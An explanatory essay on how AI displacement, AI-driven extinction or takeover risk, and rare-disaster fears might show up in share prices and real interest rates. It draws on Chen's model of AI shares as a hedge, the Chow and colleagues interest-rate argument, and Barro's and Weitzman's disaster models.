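Shares in AI companies might also pay when their owners most need money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Andrew Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors buy them partly for this reason. AI generated the paper, except for its preface and most of an appendix on how it was made. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a short outline of the model and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand.

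The model has a typical household, which invests in the stock market, and a group of AI owners, who hold private AI capital. Total consumption normally grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a probability p of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If people survive it, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Chen sets γ at 4 and β at 0.96, so an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before.

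Before a singularity, AI companies pay 15% of all dividends. The singularity shifts a fifth of the remaining 85% to them, raising their share to 32%. Because total dividends also grow, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. AI shares pay best when the household has lost income, so the household will pay extra for them.

AI shares are only a partial hedge, because much of the gain goes to assets the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that haven't gone public or don't exist yet. If the household could buy all of these, it could insure itself against the loss, and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

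Some singularities kill everyone. Chen writes ξ for the probability of extinction given that a singularity happens. The table gives share prices as multiples of the yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a singularity, p | Chance that it causes extinction, ξ | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
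| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With no chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would cost about 9.5 times their dividends. The risk of a singularity raises both prices, because even ordinary companies pay somewhat higher dividends after one, when the household badly needs the money.

A higher ξ narrows the gap in value between AI shares and other shares, because AI shares do better only in singularities that people survive. When p is 1% and ξ rises from zero to 20%, the yearly chance of a survivable singularity falls from 1% to 0.8%. AI shares lose a larger fraction of their value than other shares do, because more of that value came from survivable singularities.

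Extinction itself barely changes the ratio, as the earlier result about price ratios would suggest. The 0.8% row and the last row both have a 0.8% chance of a survivable singularity, but the last row adds a 0.2% chance of extinction. That lowers AI shares from 21.2 to 20.5 and other shares from 12.3 to 12.0. The ratio falls slightly because AI shares pay more of their dividends in the distant future.

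For these two kinds of share, ξ could also represent a takeover that left people alive but cancelled every share. This would affect their prices in the same way as extinction, because a share that pays nothing is worth nothing, however much its owner needs the money. AI shares protect the household against losing its job to AI only if the companies, or whatever controls them, keep paying shareholders.

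If the government took the AI companies without compensation in every singularity, and nothing else in the model changed, the gap would reverse. At a p of 1%, AI shares would be worth about 8.6 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. In Chen's model, taxing the AI owners and giving the money to the household would also lower the price of AI shares, because the household would need less protection. So even in this simple model, the price of AI shares depends on what investors expect from governments as well as from AI.

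The paper compares its results with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. It concedes that the match is loose, because the Nasdaq includes many companies outside AI and the S&P 500 includes many AI companies. Investors who expected large profits from AI but did not fear losing their jobs would also have pushed the Nasdaq up.

One of the two modelling flaws Chen admits in the preface is that the paper sets consumption after extinction to zero, when leaving it undefined would be cleaner. This matters because in the usual formula the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a living person's consumption approaches zero, whereas after extinction an extra dollar has no value. The price calculations avoid the problem by giving shares no payoff after extinction.

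The other flaw is in a proposition about when households would block AI development. Under the proposition, households that can't insure against losing out may block it even if AI would make the world richer, but they wouldn't if they could buy the missing AI capital. Chen says the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The paper sets the utility of extinction at zero, but its formula makes the utility of every level of consumption negative, so its household would rather be extinct than alive at any income. The share prices in the table don't depend on this proposition.

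## Whether saving and borrowing still carry the signal

Someone who expects the world to end can stop saving, even though she could never collect on a bet that it will. Chow and colleagues made this point in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it remains the main reply to the argument that nobody gains from betting on extinction. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend again.

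The three economists turned the post into a paper later that year and have revised it since. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) still argues that either rapid growth or existential risk from AI would greatly increase long-term real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version as making much the same claim.

### The Euler equation with extinction risk

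Suppose a saver gives up one unit of consumption this year and lends it at the real interest rate r. The unit she gives up is worth C₀^(−γ) to her, where C₀ is what she consumes now. Next year she gets back 1 + r units, each worth C₁^(−γ). She discounts them for impatience, β, and for the probability δ that humanity dies out in the meantime. If she can't gain by lending slightly more or slightly less, the two sides are equal:

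C₀^(−γ) = β × (1 − δ) × (1 + r) × C₁^(−γ)

Now write β as 1 ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ is the yearly rate of impatience, and let consumption grow at the rate g. Rearranging gives:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ ÷ (1 − δ)

When the numbers are small, this is very nearly:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a γ of 1, the real interest rate is about 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to about 4%. (Uncertainty about growth would lower it somewhat, for the reasons given earlier.)

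People can't all borrow at once, so if everyone wants to spend more today and the economy has only so much to consume, the rate must rise until they are content with what there is. Chow and colleagues assume for simplicity that total consumption can't adjust. In a real economy, firms could invest less and leave more for people to consume, so the rate would rise more gradually, as machines and buildings wore out.

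The forum post illustrates the effect with an extreme case, in which you see a 50% chance of extinction next year and will have the same income as this year if you survive. At an interest rate of 0%, you can borrow $10 and repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is worthwhile. You stop wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%, because you would then repay $20 half the time, or $10 on average. The exact formula gives the same answer, since 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The approximation would give 50%, so it is accurate only for small risks.

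Even at 0% you wouldn't borrow without limit, because you might survive and have to repay. Here is the best plan for someone who earns $50,000 a year and ignores impatience:

| γ | Amount borrowed at 0% | Spending this year | Spending next year, if alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,700 | $66,700 | $33,300 |
| 2 | $8,600 | $58,600 | $41,400 |
| 4 | $4,300 | $54,300 | $45,700 |

A person with a γ of 4 who saw a 50% chance of doom and could borrow without interest would bring forward less than a tenth of her income. If everyone shared her fear, the interest rate would still rise to 100%, because nobody would lend for less. But if only some people shared it, their modest borrowing would raise the rate much less.

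### The 2023 simulation

Chow and colleagues also put numbers on the effect of AI. They took the timing from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which they smoothed into a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Their 15% chance that the AI would be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human values, came from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that has since closed. In the model, misaligned AI kills everyone and aligned AI raises growth from 1.8% a year to 30%. They set impatience at 1% and γ at 1.

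The model's 30-year real interest rate is 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, which is just impatience plus growth, and 5.9% with these probabilities. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, below both. Chow and colleagues explain that simple models like this are known to predict rates that are too high, and that the difference of about three percentage points between the two simulated rates matters more than their level.

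The result depends heavily on how soon AI arrives:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the main case) | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 30-year interest rate hardly depends on whether the AI is fatal. It rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of misalignment goes from zero to 100%. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years costs 44 cents with no transformative AI, 18 cents if all such AI is aligned, and 16 cents if all of it is fatal. If aligned AI arrives ten years before the bond pays, people will be about 14 times as rich by then, and an extra dollar will be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. Extinction would reduce that value from a fourteenth to zero, which is a small further drop.

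Interest rates can help someone estimate when transformative AI will arrive, but they can't show whether people fear extinction or hope to get rich.

The extinction term is at least more dependable than the growth term. Chow and colleagues consider models with uninsurable income, overlapping generations and habit formation, and mortality risk raises the interest rate in all of them. Growth doesn't always raise it. If people care only about their consumption relative to others', or if new goods keep money as useful as ever, the prospect of explosive growth leaves the rate unchanged. In the model described in the abstract on Marginal Revolution, AI-driven growth slightly lowers yields at every maturity. If that model is right, hopes of growth could offset part of the effect that fear of extinction has on rates, and a flat interest rate wouldn't show that investors were calm.

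### Borrowing against doom

A trader who sells borrowed bonds needs other investors to come round to her view before the end, but Chow and colleagues emphasise that someone who takes out a loan and spends it has already benefited. In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) rejects most of their argument but accepts this part, writing that an investor who expects transformative AI soon will just consume more. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.)

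But she has to find a suitable loan. Suppose the real interest rate is 3% and she sees a 2% yearly chance of extinction. Ideally she would borrow $100,000 and repay it all, with interest, after 30 years. She would then owe about $243,000, but she sees only a 55% chance of having to pay it, so the loan costs her the equivalent of $55,000 today. Few lenders would offer this to a private person, particularly one who planned to be poorer by the time the money was due. They usually want regular payments. If she repays about $5,100 a year instead, she pays most of the money while she is still likely to be alive, which raises the loan's cost to about $78,000 and removes half of her advantage.

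Lenders also want collateral, which for most households means a house. A reader commenting on *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* reports that investors who expect transformative AI soon find cheap 30-year mortgages attractive. But buying a house with a mortgage doesn't bring much consumption forward, because the house provides shelter over decades that these investors doubt they have. They would do better to borrow against a house they already own and spend the cash. People without property can do little more than stop saving, which isn't an option for those who have no savings.

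People who expect extinction or AI takeover also need something worth buying early. Some purchases, such as a long holiday, are easier to bring forward than others, such as medical care in old age. Chow and colleagues suggest "impatient philanthropy", which means spending the money now on charity, including research to make AI safer. This suits people who have nothing more to buy for themselves, and it affects interest rates in the same way as personal spending because both use money now.

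### Playing to your outs

Critics of the interest-rate argument say people should plan for the futures in which humanity survives, because their choices make no difference if it goes extinct. In the futures where it survives, they will be glad of their savings. Card players call this reasoning "playing to your outs." If only one card can save you, you should play as though you are about to draw it.

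Suppose someone offers to lend you $10,000 today if you repay $15,000 next year, and you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by then. By the card player's reasoning, you should refuse, even though you would repay only $7,500 on average, $2,500 less than you borrowed. You will be dead in one case whether or not you borrow, and in the other borrowing leaves you $5,000 worse off.

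The card player's rule works because only the result of the game counts. But a person's last year counts even if nothing follows it, and she benefits from using the $10,000 in that year. The Euler equation already includes the future in which she survives and has to repay, with a weight of one half. Applying the card player's rule would mean counting only that future, which would be correct only if she got no benefit from extra money today.

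The objection is much stronger if the benefit is merely small. Take someone with $1 million to spend over 40 years, a γ of 1 and no interest on her savings. If she expects to live, she spends $25,000 a year. If she then learns of a 20% chance of extinction in ten years, her best plan is to spend about $29,400 a year for the first ten years and about $23,500 afterwards. That is an 18% rise in spending at first, and if everyone attempted it, the interest rate would have to move. But changing her plan benefits her only as much as an extra $125 or so a year would. Even at a 50% chance of extinction, the gain is worth only about $1,400 a year. Loan fees or a mild dislike of thinking about the subject could easily outweigh the $125.

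So the theory predicts a clear change in the interest rate from saving and borrowing decisions that most people could get wrong without ending up much worse off. Chow and colleagues found essentially no existing evidence on how interest rates respond to extinction risk, and rely instead on studies of individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner.

People might also save to improve their chances of survival. Money spent on safety research today raises interest rates, like any other spending, but money saved for a later emergency lowers them. One person's savings will rarely change the odds for humanity. Someone who thinks her savings could keep her alive is preparing for a disaster that some people survive, and fear of such a disaster tends to increase saving.

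### Whose fear moves the rate

In the simplest model, everybody has the same beliefs. When beliefs differ, Chow and colleagues say, asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. This is exactly right for δ if γ is 1 and people can trade freely. Suppose some investors see a 10% yearly chance of extinction and everyone else sees none. If those investors own 1% of all wealth, the interest rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. They need to own 5% to raise it by half a point.

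Jakob puts the world's assets at $500 trillion or more, so 5% would be at least $25 trillion. He doubts that a few rich people could have much effect even if they tried, because they already buy nearly everything they want. In the model, a believer with $1 billion raises her spending from about $10 million a year to about $110 million, which is hard to do without giving most of the money away. He concludes that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save, so he thinks interest rates reflect the beliefs of well-off American and European households rather than the knowledge of the best-informed investors.

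Chow and colleagues argue that even if consumers are short-sighted, interest rates will reflect the danger as long as traders in financial markets foresee it. This argument works for most news, since a few well-informed traders can bet against everyone else, but less well for extinction. Traders who foresee extinction must either spend their money or hope that the short-sighted consumers recognize the danger in time for the bet to pay off.

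Limits on borrowing reduce the believers' influence further. Once they have spent what they own and can't get more credit, they drop out of the bond market, and the interest rate depends on those who still want to save, mostly people who expect to survive. Similarly, in the paper's model with uninsurable incomes, the household most eager to save sets the rate. Even with good credit, if believers spent this quickly, their share of the world's wealth would halve in about seven years, provided no catastrophe happened first.

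Some people who expect transformative AI soon invest their money rather than spend it. The reader who commented on mortgages knows many such investors, and writes that they buy AI shares because the returns are better than those from betting on interest rates. They also give some weight to futures in which property rights survive. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which had about $1.5 billion and was betting on rapid AI progress. By comparison, private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury debt when the forum post appeared.

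### What half a percentage point could mean

Suppose the 30-year real interest rate rises by half a point, everyone shares the same beliefs, and none of the difficulties above apply. If fear of extinction explains the whole rise, δ has risen by 0.5% a year, which adds up to a 14% chance of extinction over 30 years. If growth explains it, expected growth has risen by half a point if γ is 1, or a quarter of a point if γ is 2. In the 2023 simulation, the same half point means a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. With the simulation's 15% chance of misalignment, that is only a 1.5% chance of extinction by then. So the same rise could reflect a fear of extinction nearly ten times as large under one explanation as under another.

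A change in real interest rates could also have nothing to do with AI. Rachel (2025), in *A Capital Market Equilibrium Perspective on the Natural Rate of Interest*, estimates that changes in the supply of savings and the demand for capital have lowered the underlying real rate in rich countries by about five percentage points since 1970, or roughly half a point every five or six years. Subtracting these forces and attributing the remainder to extinction risk would require a very precise estimate, since a 10% error would amount to half a point.

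Real interest rates have moved even more over shorter periods. The American 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. By March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If growing fear of extinction had caused all of the increase since the end of 2022, it would imply a 29% chance of extinction over 30 years. Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic is mainly due to central banks fighting inflation. He also thinks companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up, so AI can raise rates even if investors don't fear extinction.

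When the Future of Life Institute asked him how anyone would know why rates had risen, he said there was no definitive way, though other prices could serve as a check. For example, if shares in chipmakers rise along with interest rates, investors may be expecting AI to succeed. This check is of little use for extinction, because extinction would make the shares worthless.

The timing of the danger might make it slightly easier to detect in interest rates. A 20% chance of extinction 15 years from now would add about 0.75 percentage points to the 30-year rate and nothing to the 10-year rate. But a drop in pension funds' demand for very long bonds could produce the same gap.

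A large fear would be easier to detect in interest rates. If nearly all the world's savers believed in a 10% yearly chance of extinction and acted on it, real rates would be at least ten percentage points higher, and in the inflation-linked data that Chow and colleagues examined, they had never gone above 5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that savers as a group are not acting as though extinction is near. They are much weaker evidence about a risk of half a percent a year, which would still give a child born today about a one in three chance of seeing the end of humanity by the age of 80.

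## Rare-disaster models and why extinction behaves differently

Interest rates can also stay low because investors fear a catastrophe they expect to survive. Economists use the term rare disaster for a large fall in consumption that leaves people alive and some assets still paying. The Great Depression was one, and so was the Second World War in much of Europe. People who fear such a disaster save more and accept a lower rate.

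In 1985, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that the standard model produced almost no equity premium. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that fear of a rare crash could explain the premium. He added to the model a small yearly chance of a crash on the scale of the Great Depression. Shares do badly in such a crash and safe bonds don't, so investors who fear one want a high return on shares and accept a very low return on bonds.

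Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone's consumption halves next year, and γ is 4. After the disaster, an extra dollar would be worth 2⁴, or 16, times as much as before. Compared with a world without danger, the prices of a safe bond and of a share whose dividend halves along with consumption are:

- Bond: (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 16) = 1.15
- Share: (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 0.5 × 16) = 1.07

With a 1% chance of extinction instead, both are 0.99, because neither pays anything that anyone can use. If the real interest rate without danger is 3%, the results are:

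| | No danger | 1% chance of losing half of consumption | 1% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a bond that promises $100 | $97 | $112 | $96 |
| Real interest rate | 3% | −10% | 4% |
| Price of a share that normally pays $100 | $97 | $104 | $96 |
| Average return on the share | 3% | −4% | 3% |
| Equity premium | 0 | 6 points | 0 |

(The averages count extinction as a total loss, so in the last column the bond also returns 3% on average, although it promises 4%.)

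Disaster risk and extinction risk move the interest rate in opposite directions, and only disaster risk creates an equity premium. Chow and colleagues make the second point when they distinguish their work from research on rare disasters. Extinction would make the return on both shares and bonds −100%, so it can't explain why shares have earned more than bonds.

### How often disasters happen

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, argues that Rietz was basically right, and that other economists dismissed him because they thought his crashes were unrealistically large and frequent. Barro therefore counted real disasters, which he defined as cumulative falls of at least 15% in real GDP per person over any number of consecutive years.

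He found 60 of them in 35 countries during the twentieth century, or 1.7 per hundred country-years. He left out five slumps that followed wars, because they mostly reflected cuts in military spending. The average loss was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, was 64%. The United States lost 31% between 1929 and 1933. Among the twenty developed countries in the sample, only Switzerland and the United Kingdom escaped. (All 35 had nearly continuous records, which may bias the count.)

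Barro then put these disasters into the standard model, with γ at 4:

| | No disasters | Disasters at 1.7% a year | Disasters at 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on government bills | 12.7% | 3.5% | −0.7% |
| Average return on shares | 12.8% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Equity premium | 0.2% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Equity premium if companies also borrow | 0.2% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Share price as a multiple of earnings | 9.7 | 19.6 | 37.0 |

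In the seven large economies he examined, shares returned an average of 8.7% from 1954 to 2004 and bills 1.7%, a premium of 7 points. The model comes much closer to this premium when it includes disasters.

But the fit depends heavily on γ. If γ is 3, the premium with company borrowing drops from 5.4% to 2.4%. Barro and Jin (2016), in *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks*, use consumption data for 42 economies and need a γ of about 6 to match average returns, though they still attribute most of the premium to rare events. Economists can estimate the frequency and size of disasters from history, but they usually choose γ, which represents how much people dread disasters, to make the prices fit. Tsai and Wachter (2015), in *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing*, nevertheless describe the approach as a leading contender to explain share prices and interest rates.

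### Two fears that cancel

If investors fear both kinds of event, the interest rate reflects the difference between the two effects. Write p for the yearly chance of a disaster and b for the fraction of consumption it destroys. For small risks, the earlier formula for the interest rate becomes:

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − p × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

For a loss of half and a γ of 4, the square bracket is 15. A p of 0.01 ÷ 15, or about 0.07%, therefore cancels a 1% yearly chance of extinction. The table gives the yearly chance of disaster needed to cancel that same 1% under other assumptions:

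| Loss of consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| 50% | 0.33% | 0.07% |
| 75% | 0.07% | 0.004% |

A 0.07% chance, or about 1 in 1,500, is small by historical standards. Ten of Barro's 60 disasters destroyed 45% or more of GDP per person, a rate of about 0.29% a year. If investors raised their estimate of that rate from 0.29% to 0.35%, they could also come to believe in a 1% yearly chance of extinction without any change in the interest rate.

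Barro's own model, which mixes losses of different sizes and allows for some default on bills, gives a similar result. Each additional percentage point of p lowers the average return on bills by 5.3 points, so an increase in p from 1.7% to 1.9% would hide the effect of the 1% chance of extinction.

An unchanged interest rate could therefore mean that investors fear neither a survivable catastrophe nor extinction, or that they have come to fear both more. The second is plausible for AI, because the same news could make both seem more likely.

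Share prices could in principle separate the two cases, because added fear of disaster would raise the equity premium and fear of extinction wouldn't. But with a loss of half and a γ of 4, the disaster risk that offsets the effect of a 1% chance of extinction raises the premium by only about half a percentage point. That would be hard to detect, because US share returns have varied so much that even fifty years of data leave the average return uncertain by more than two percentage points in either direction.

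### When the risk itself changes

Barro's basic model keeps p constant, and share prices in it vary far too little. In years without a disaster, share returns in the model have a standard deviation of about 2%, compared with about 23% in the seven economies he studied. He suggests that investors' estimates of p rise and fall. Changes in p with a standard deviation of only 0.34 percentage points a year would move share prices, relative to earnings, by about 20% a year. They would also move the return on bills by 1.8 points, which matches the American record.

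That makes extinction risk even harder to detect. On these figures, an ordinary year's change in the fear of disaster moves the interest rate as much as a change of 1.8 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction would. The effect of a half-percent extinction risk would be much smaller than this usual noise.

In the model, greater fear of disaster raises share prices relative to earnings, as the calibration table shows, because people become so eager to save that they bid up even risky assets. Real share prices usually fall on frightening news. Jessica Wachter (2013) builds a model in which share prices fall when the danger grows. She treats people's aversion to risk and their willingness to move spending between years as two separate parameters, and assumes that dividends fall more than consumption in a disaster. Xavier Gabaix (2012) instead lets investors change their minds about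 how much of its value each asset would keep in a disaster, so a share can lose value even if the chance of a disaster stays the same.

### Bonds that fail in the disaster

The discussion so far has assumed that the safe bond always pays in full, but in real disasters government debt often failed to protect investors. Barro finds that government bills earned 7.5% a year after inflation in the Great Depression, while shares lost 15.3%. In the Second World War, in the five countries with data for both, bills lost 18% a year and shares 13.5%. Italian bills lost more than half of their value each year between 1943 and 1945. Most governments did repay their debts, but in money that inflation had made nearly worthless.

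Barro judges that 25 of the 60 disasters involved partial default of this sort, so he puts the chance of default in a disaster at 40%. He assumes bondholders in a default lose the same fraction as the economy does. In the simple example, a bond that lost half its value whenever consumption halved would be worth as much as the share, and there would be no equity premium.

A bond can lose a great deal in a disaster and still be valuable. If consumption halves and γ is 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much as usual, so a bond that pays one-sixteenth of what it promised, about 6 cents on the dollar, is as useful as one that pays in full in a normal year. Fear of disaster therefore raises the bond's price if investors expect to recover more than 6 cents and lowers it, as fear of extinction does, if they expect less.

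Default was also Barro's answer to an objection from Mehra and Prescott. They argued that if investors feared nuclear war, Rietz's theory implied real interest rates should have been low when war seemed likely and higher once the danger receded, and that this hadn't happened. Barro replied that a nuclear war would probably also stop governments from paying their debts, especially "if it led to the end of the world". A greater risk of war lowers interest rates but a greater risk of default raises them, so the theory makes no clear prediction for an event like the Cuban missile crisis. By his estimate, an increase in the disaster probability p from 1.7% to 1.8% lowers the return on bills unless the chance of default rises from 40% to at least about 49%.

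This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone who can choose the chance of default after seeing the interest rate can explain a rise, a fall or no change.

Interest rates seem to have fallen in some wars and risen in others. Barro estimates that the expected real rate on short-term American debt fell to about −7% in 1864 and again in 1942, and thinks fear of further disasters is the most promising explanation. His estimates for those years rely on a simple statistical forecast of inflation, and he acknowledges that conscription, rationing and patriotic saving could have contributed. Chow and colleagues point to long-run estimates in which real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and suspect that lenders feared they would not be repaid. The effect of war on interest rates therefore depends partly on how far lenders trust the borrower.

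### The break at total loss

Extinction might seem to be the limit of a very bad disaster, the point at which the loss reaches 100%. The formula behaves quite differently. The table again assumes a 1% chance of the event, a γ of 4 and a bond that pays in full in any disaster:

| Event | Value of an extra dollar afterwards | Price of the bond, relative to no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 50% | 16 | 1.15 |
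| Consumption falls by 75% | 256 | 3.55 |
| Consumption falls by 90% | 10,000 | 101 |
| Consumption falls by 99% | 100 million | About 1 million |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.99 |

The value of a dollar grows without limit as the loss of consumption approaches 100%, then drops to zero at extinction. If an investor decided that the worst case was extinction rather than a life on 1% of today's consumption, the most she would pay for the bond would fall from a million times the normal price to slightly below normal.

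The million is absurd, since people can't pay more than they own. The formula fails because it lets consumption shrink indefinitely while the consumer stays alive. Someone who now spends $50,000 a year would have $1.37 a day after a 99% loss. Many people would die before that point, and the formula should count their deaths.

A better calculation multiplies the value of an extra dollar after the event, relative to its normal value, by the investor's chance of surviving and by the fraction of the promised amount that the bond pays. If the result is above 1, fear of the event raises the bond's price. For survivors whose consumption halves, an extra dollar is worth 16 times its normal value. If half of all people die and the bond pays half of what it promised, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4, so fear still raises the price. If only a quarter of people survive and the bond pays a quarter, the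 result is 1 and the price doesn't change.

This ignores heirs, whose claims would make the bond slightly more valuable. In this model, an event could kill most of humanity and still affect bond prices as a depression would, as long as someone kept paying. In practice, a government that had lost three-quarters of its taxpayers would probably struggle to pay even a quarter of its debts.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

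The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in the economics of climate change. In the last table, the chance of a disaster was 1% whatever its size, but larger disasters are presumably less likely. The price of a safe bond depends on whether the probability falls faster than the value of a dollar rises as disasters get larger.

With a γ of 4, each further halving of consumption makes a dollar worth 16 times as much. If each halving is one-twentieth as likely as the one before, it adds four-fifths as much to the bond's price as the previous one did, and the total is finite. If each is one-tenth as likely, it adds 1.6 times as much, and the total is infinite.

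Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that beliefs about the climate should have fat tails, which means that the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. People have only a limited record of how the climate and the economy behave, so they can't place narrow enough bounds on the damage. His dismal theorem concerns how much people should give up today for one certain unit of consumption later, which is the price of a safe bond. In his main case, the probability falls so slowly that this amount is infinite for any γ above zero.

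Actual bonds have ordinary prices, perhaps because investors don't hold the beliefs Weitzman describes. Investors may also not expect bonds to pay in the worst cases, or may expect to die in those cases.

Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. One way to avoid the infinite result is to set a floor below which consumption can't fall. Weitzman himself used one, and related it to how much people will pay to avoid death. But the answer then depends heavily on the floor. Suppose the first halving of consumption has a 1% chance and each further one is 10 times less likely. A safe bond then costs about 3.5 times its normal price if people can't live on less than 1/32 of today's consumption, and about 30 times if they can survive on about a thousandth.

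Whoever sets the floor also decides which losses count as extinction and so add nothing to the bond's price. The price is most sensitive to the line between bare survival and extinction, and nobody has data on losses near that line.

A bond's price depends on how much one more dollar would help, while the amount people would pay to prevent an event depends on everything they would lose. Bond prices therefore can't show that extinction is a smaller loss than a disaster. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of her own death would, at the same rate, pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. That extinction risk lowers the price of a $97 bond by only about 10 cents.

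Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang (2013) studied this willingness to pay for catastrophes that destroy part of the world's capital. They inferred the frequency and size of such shocks from economic and financial data, then calculated the permanent tax on consumption that people would accept to limit the damage. In the simple example, with a γ of 4, people would give up about 2.2% of next year's consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing half of it. That is over four times the average loss of 0.5%.

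The method works because people own the capital that the catastrophe would destroy, so their fear affects the premium on shares. Extinction adds nothing to that premium. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would need other sources for its probability and for the value people place on being alive.

### AI outcomes that fit a disaster model

An AI catastrophe belongs in a disaster model if many people survive it and some of their financial claims still pay. A cyberattack that shut down banks and power grids for months could qualify, as could a war or an engineered pandemic that left most governments standing. An AI takeover would qualify if people kept their bonds and the bonds still paid enough to matter. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of a technology that might cause this kind of disaster. The model is about how quickly society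 should adopt the technology, not about asset prices. In the model, slow adoption is best if adoption can't be reversed.

A singularity that people survive could also be a disaster for those who lose their jobs. In Chen's displacement model, it makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the household, so a 1% yearly chance of it would raise the price of a safe one-year bond by about 2%. If one singularity in five caused extinction, the price would still rise by about 1.5%. Interest rates could therefore fall even as investors became more afraid of extinction.

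The lower safe rate and wider equity premium in the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces are also the two classic effects of disaster risk.

In another recent paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter apply the same mathematics to rare booms. They start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital investment in 2025, and from forecasts that the firms would spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms expect a rare boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold, and then add a two-year period with a 50% chance each year of another boom of the same size.

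A possible boom raises interest rates, but by less than an equally likely survivable disaster lowers them. With a γ of 4, a 1% chance that everyone's consumption doubles next year lowers the price of a safe bond by about 0.94%, almost as much as a 1% chance of extinction.

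## Investors who will die before the event

Disaster models usually describe a single household that lives forever unless a catastrophe kills it. Real investors may have 20 or 40 years left to live, and the managers who invest for them often have to show results every quarter. If extinction is most likely to come 80 years from now, they might all seem to have no reason to care.

On the standard view, investors who will die before the event still care about it because they will want to sell their claims. Someone who buys a claim today cares what the next owner will pay for it, and the next owner cares what the one after will pay.

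Suppose a claim pays $1,000 once, in 100 years, if anyone is alive. Five people own it in turn, for 20 years each. The interest rate without danger is 2%, and there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out in the last 20 years. (Survivors value an extra dollar as much as they would have anyway.)

| Year of purchase | Buyer | Price with no danger | Price if every buyer looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
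| 0 | First | $138 | $110 |
| 20 | Second | $205 | $164 |
| 40 | Third | $305 | $244 |
| 60 | Fourth | $453 | $362 |
| 80 | Fifth | $673 | $538 |

The first owner sells 60 years before the danger begins. But if she paid $138, she would get only $164 when she sold, a return of 0.9% a year instead of 2%. She therefore offers $110, 20% less.

This argument holds even if no buyer cares about posterity, as long as each expects the next one to take the danger into account. If everyone knew that the fifth buyer would ignore it and pay $673, the first four would pay the full price too, even if they were sure the danger was real. Property leases of 99 and 999 years offer a test of whether actual buyers look this far ahead.

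### Where the chain breaks

Suppose each owner who knows about the danger thinks there is only an 80% chance that the next buyer knows, and a buyer who doesn't know pays the full price. A fifth buyer who knows still pays 20% less. A fourth buyer who knows expects to lose only 16% on the resale price, and the first buyer expects to lose only 8%. If the chance of knowing is 50%, the first buyer pays 1.25% less.

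More frequent trading makes this worse. If the claim were sold every year until year 80, and each new buyer had a 99% chance of knowing, the first price would fall by about 9%.

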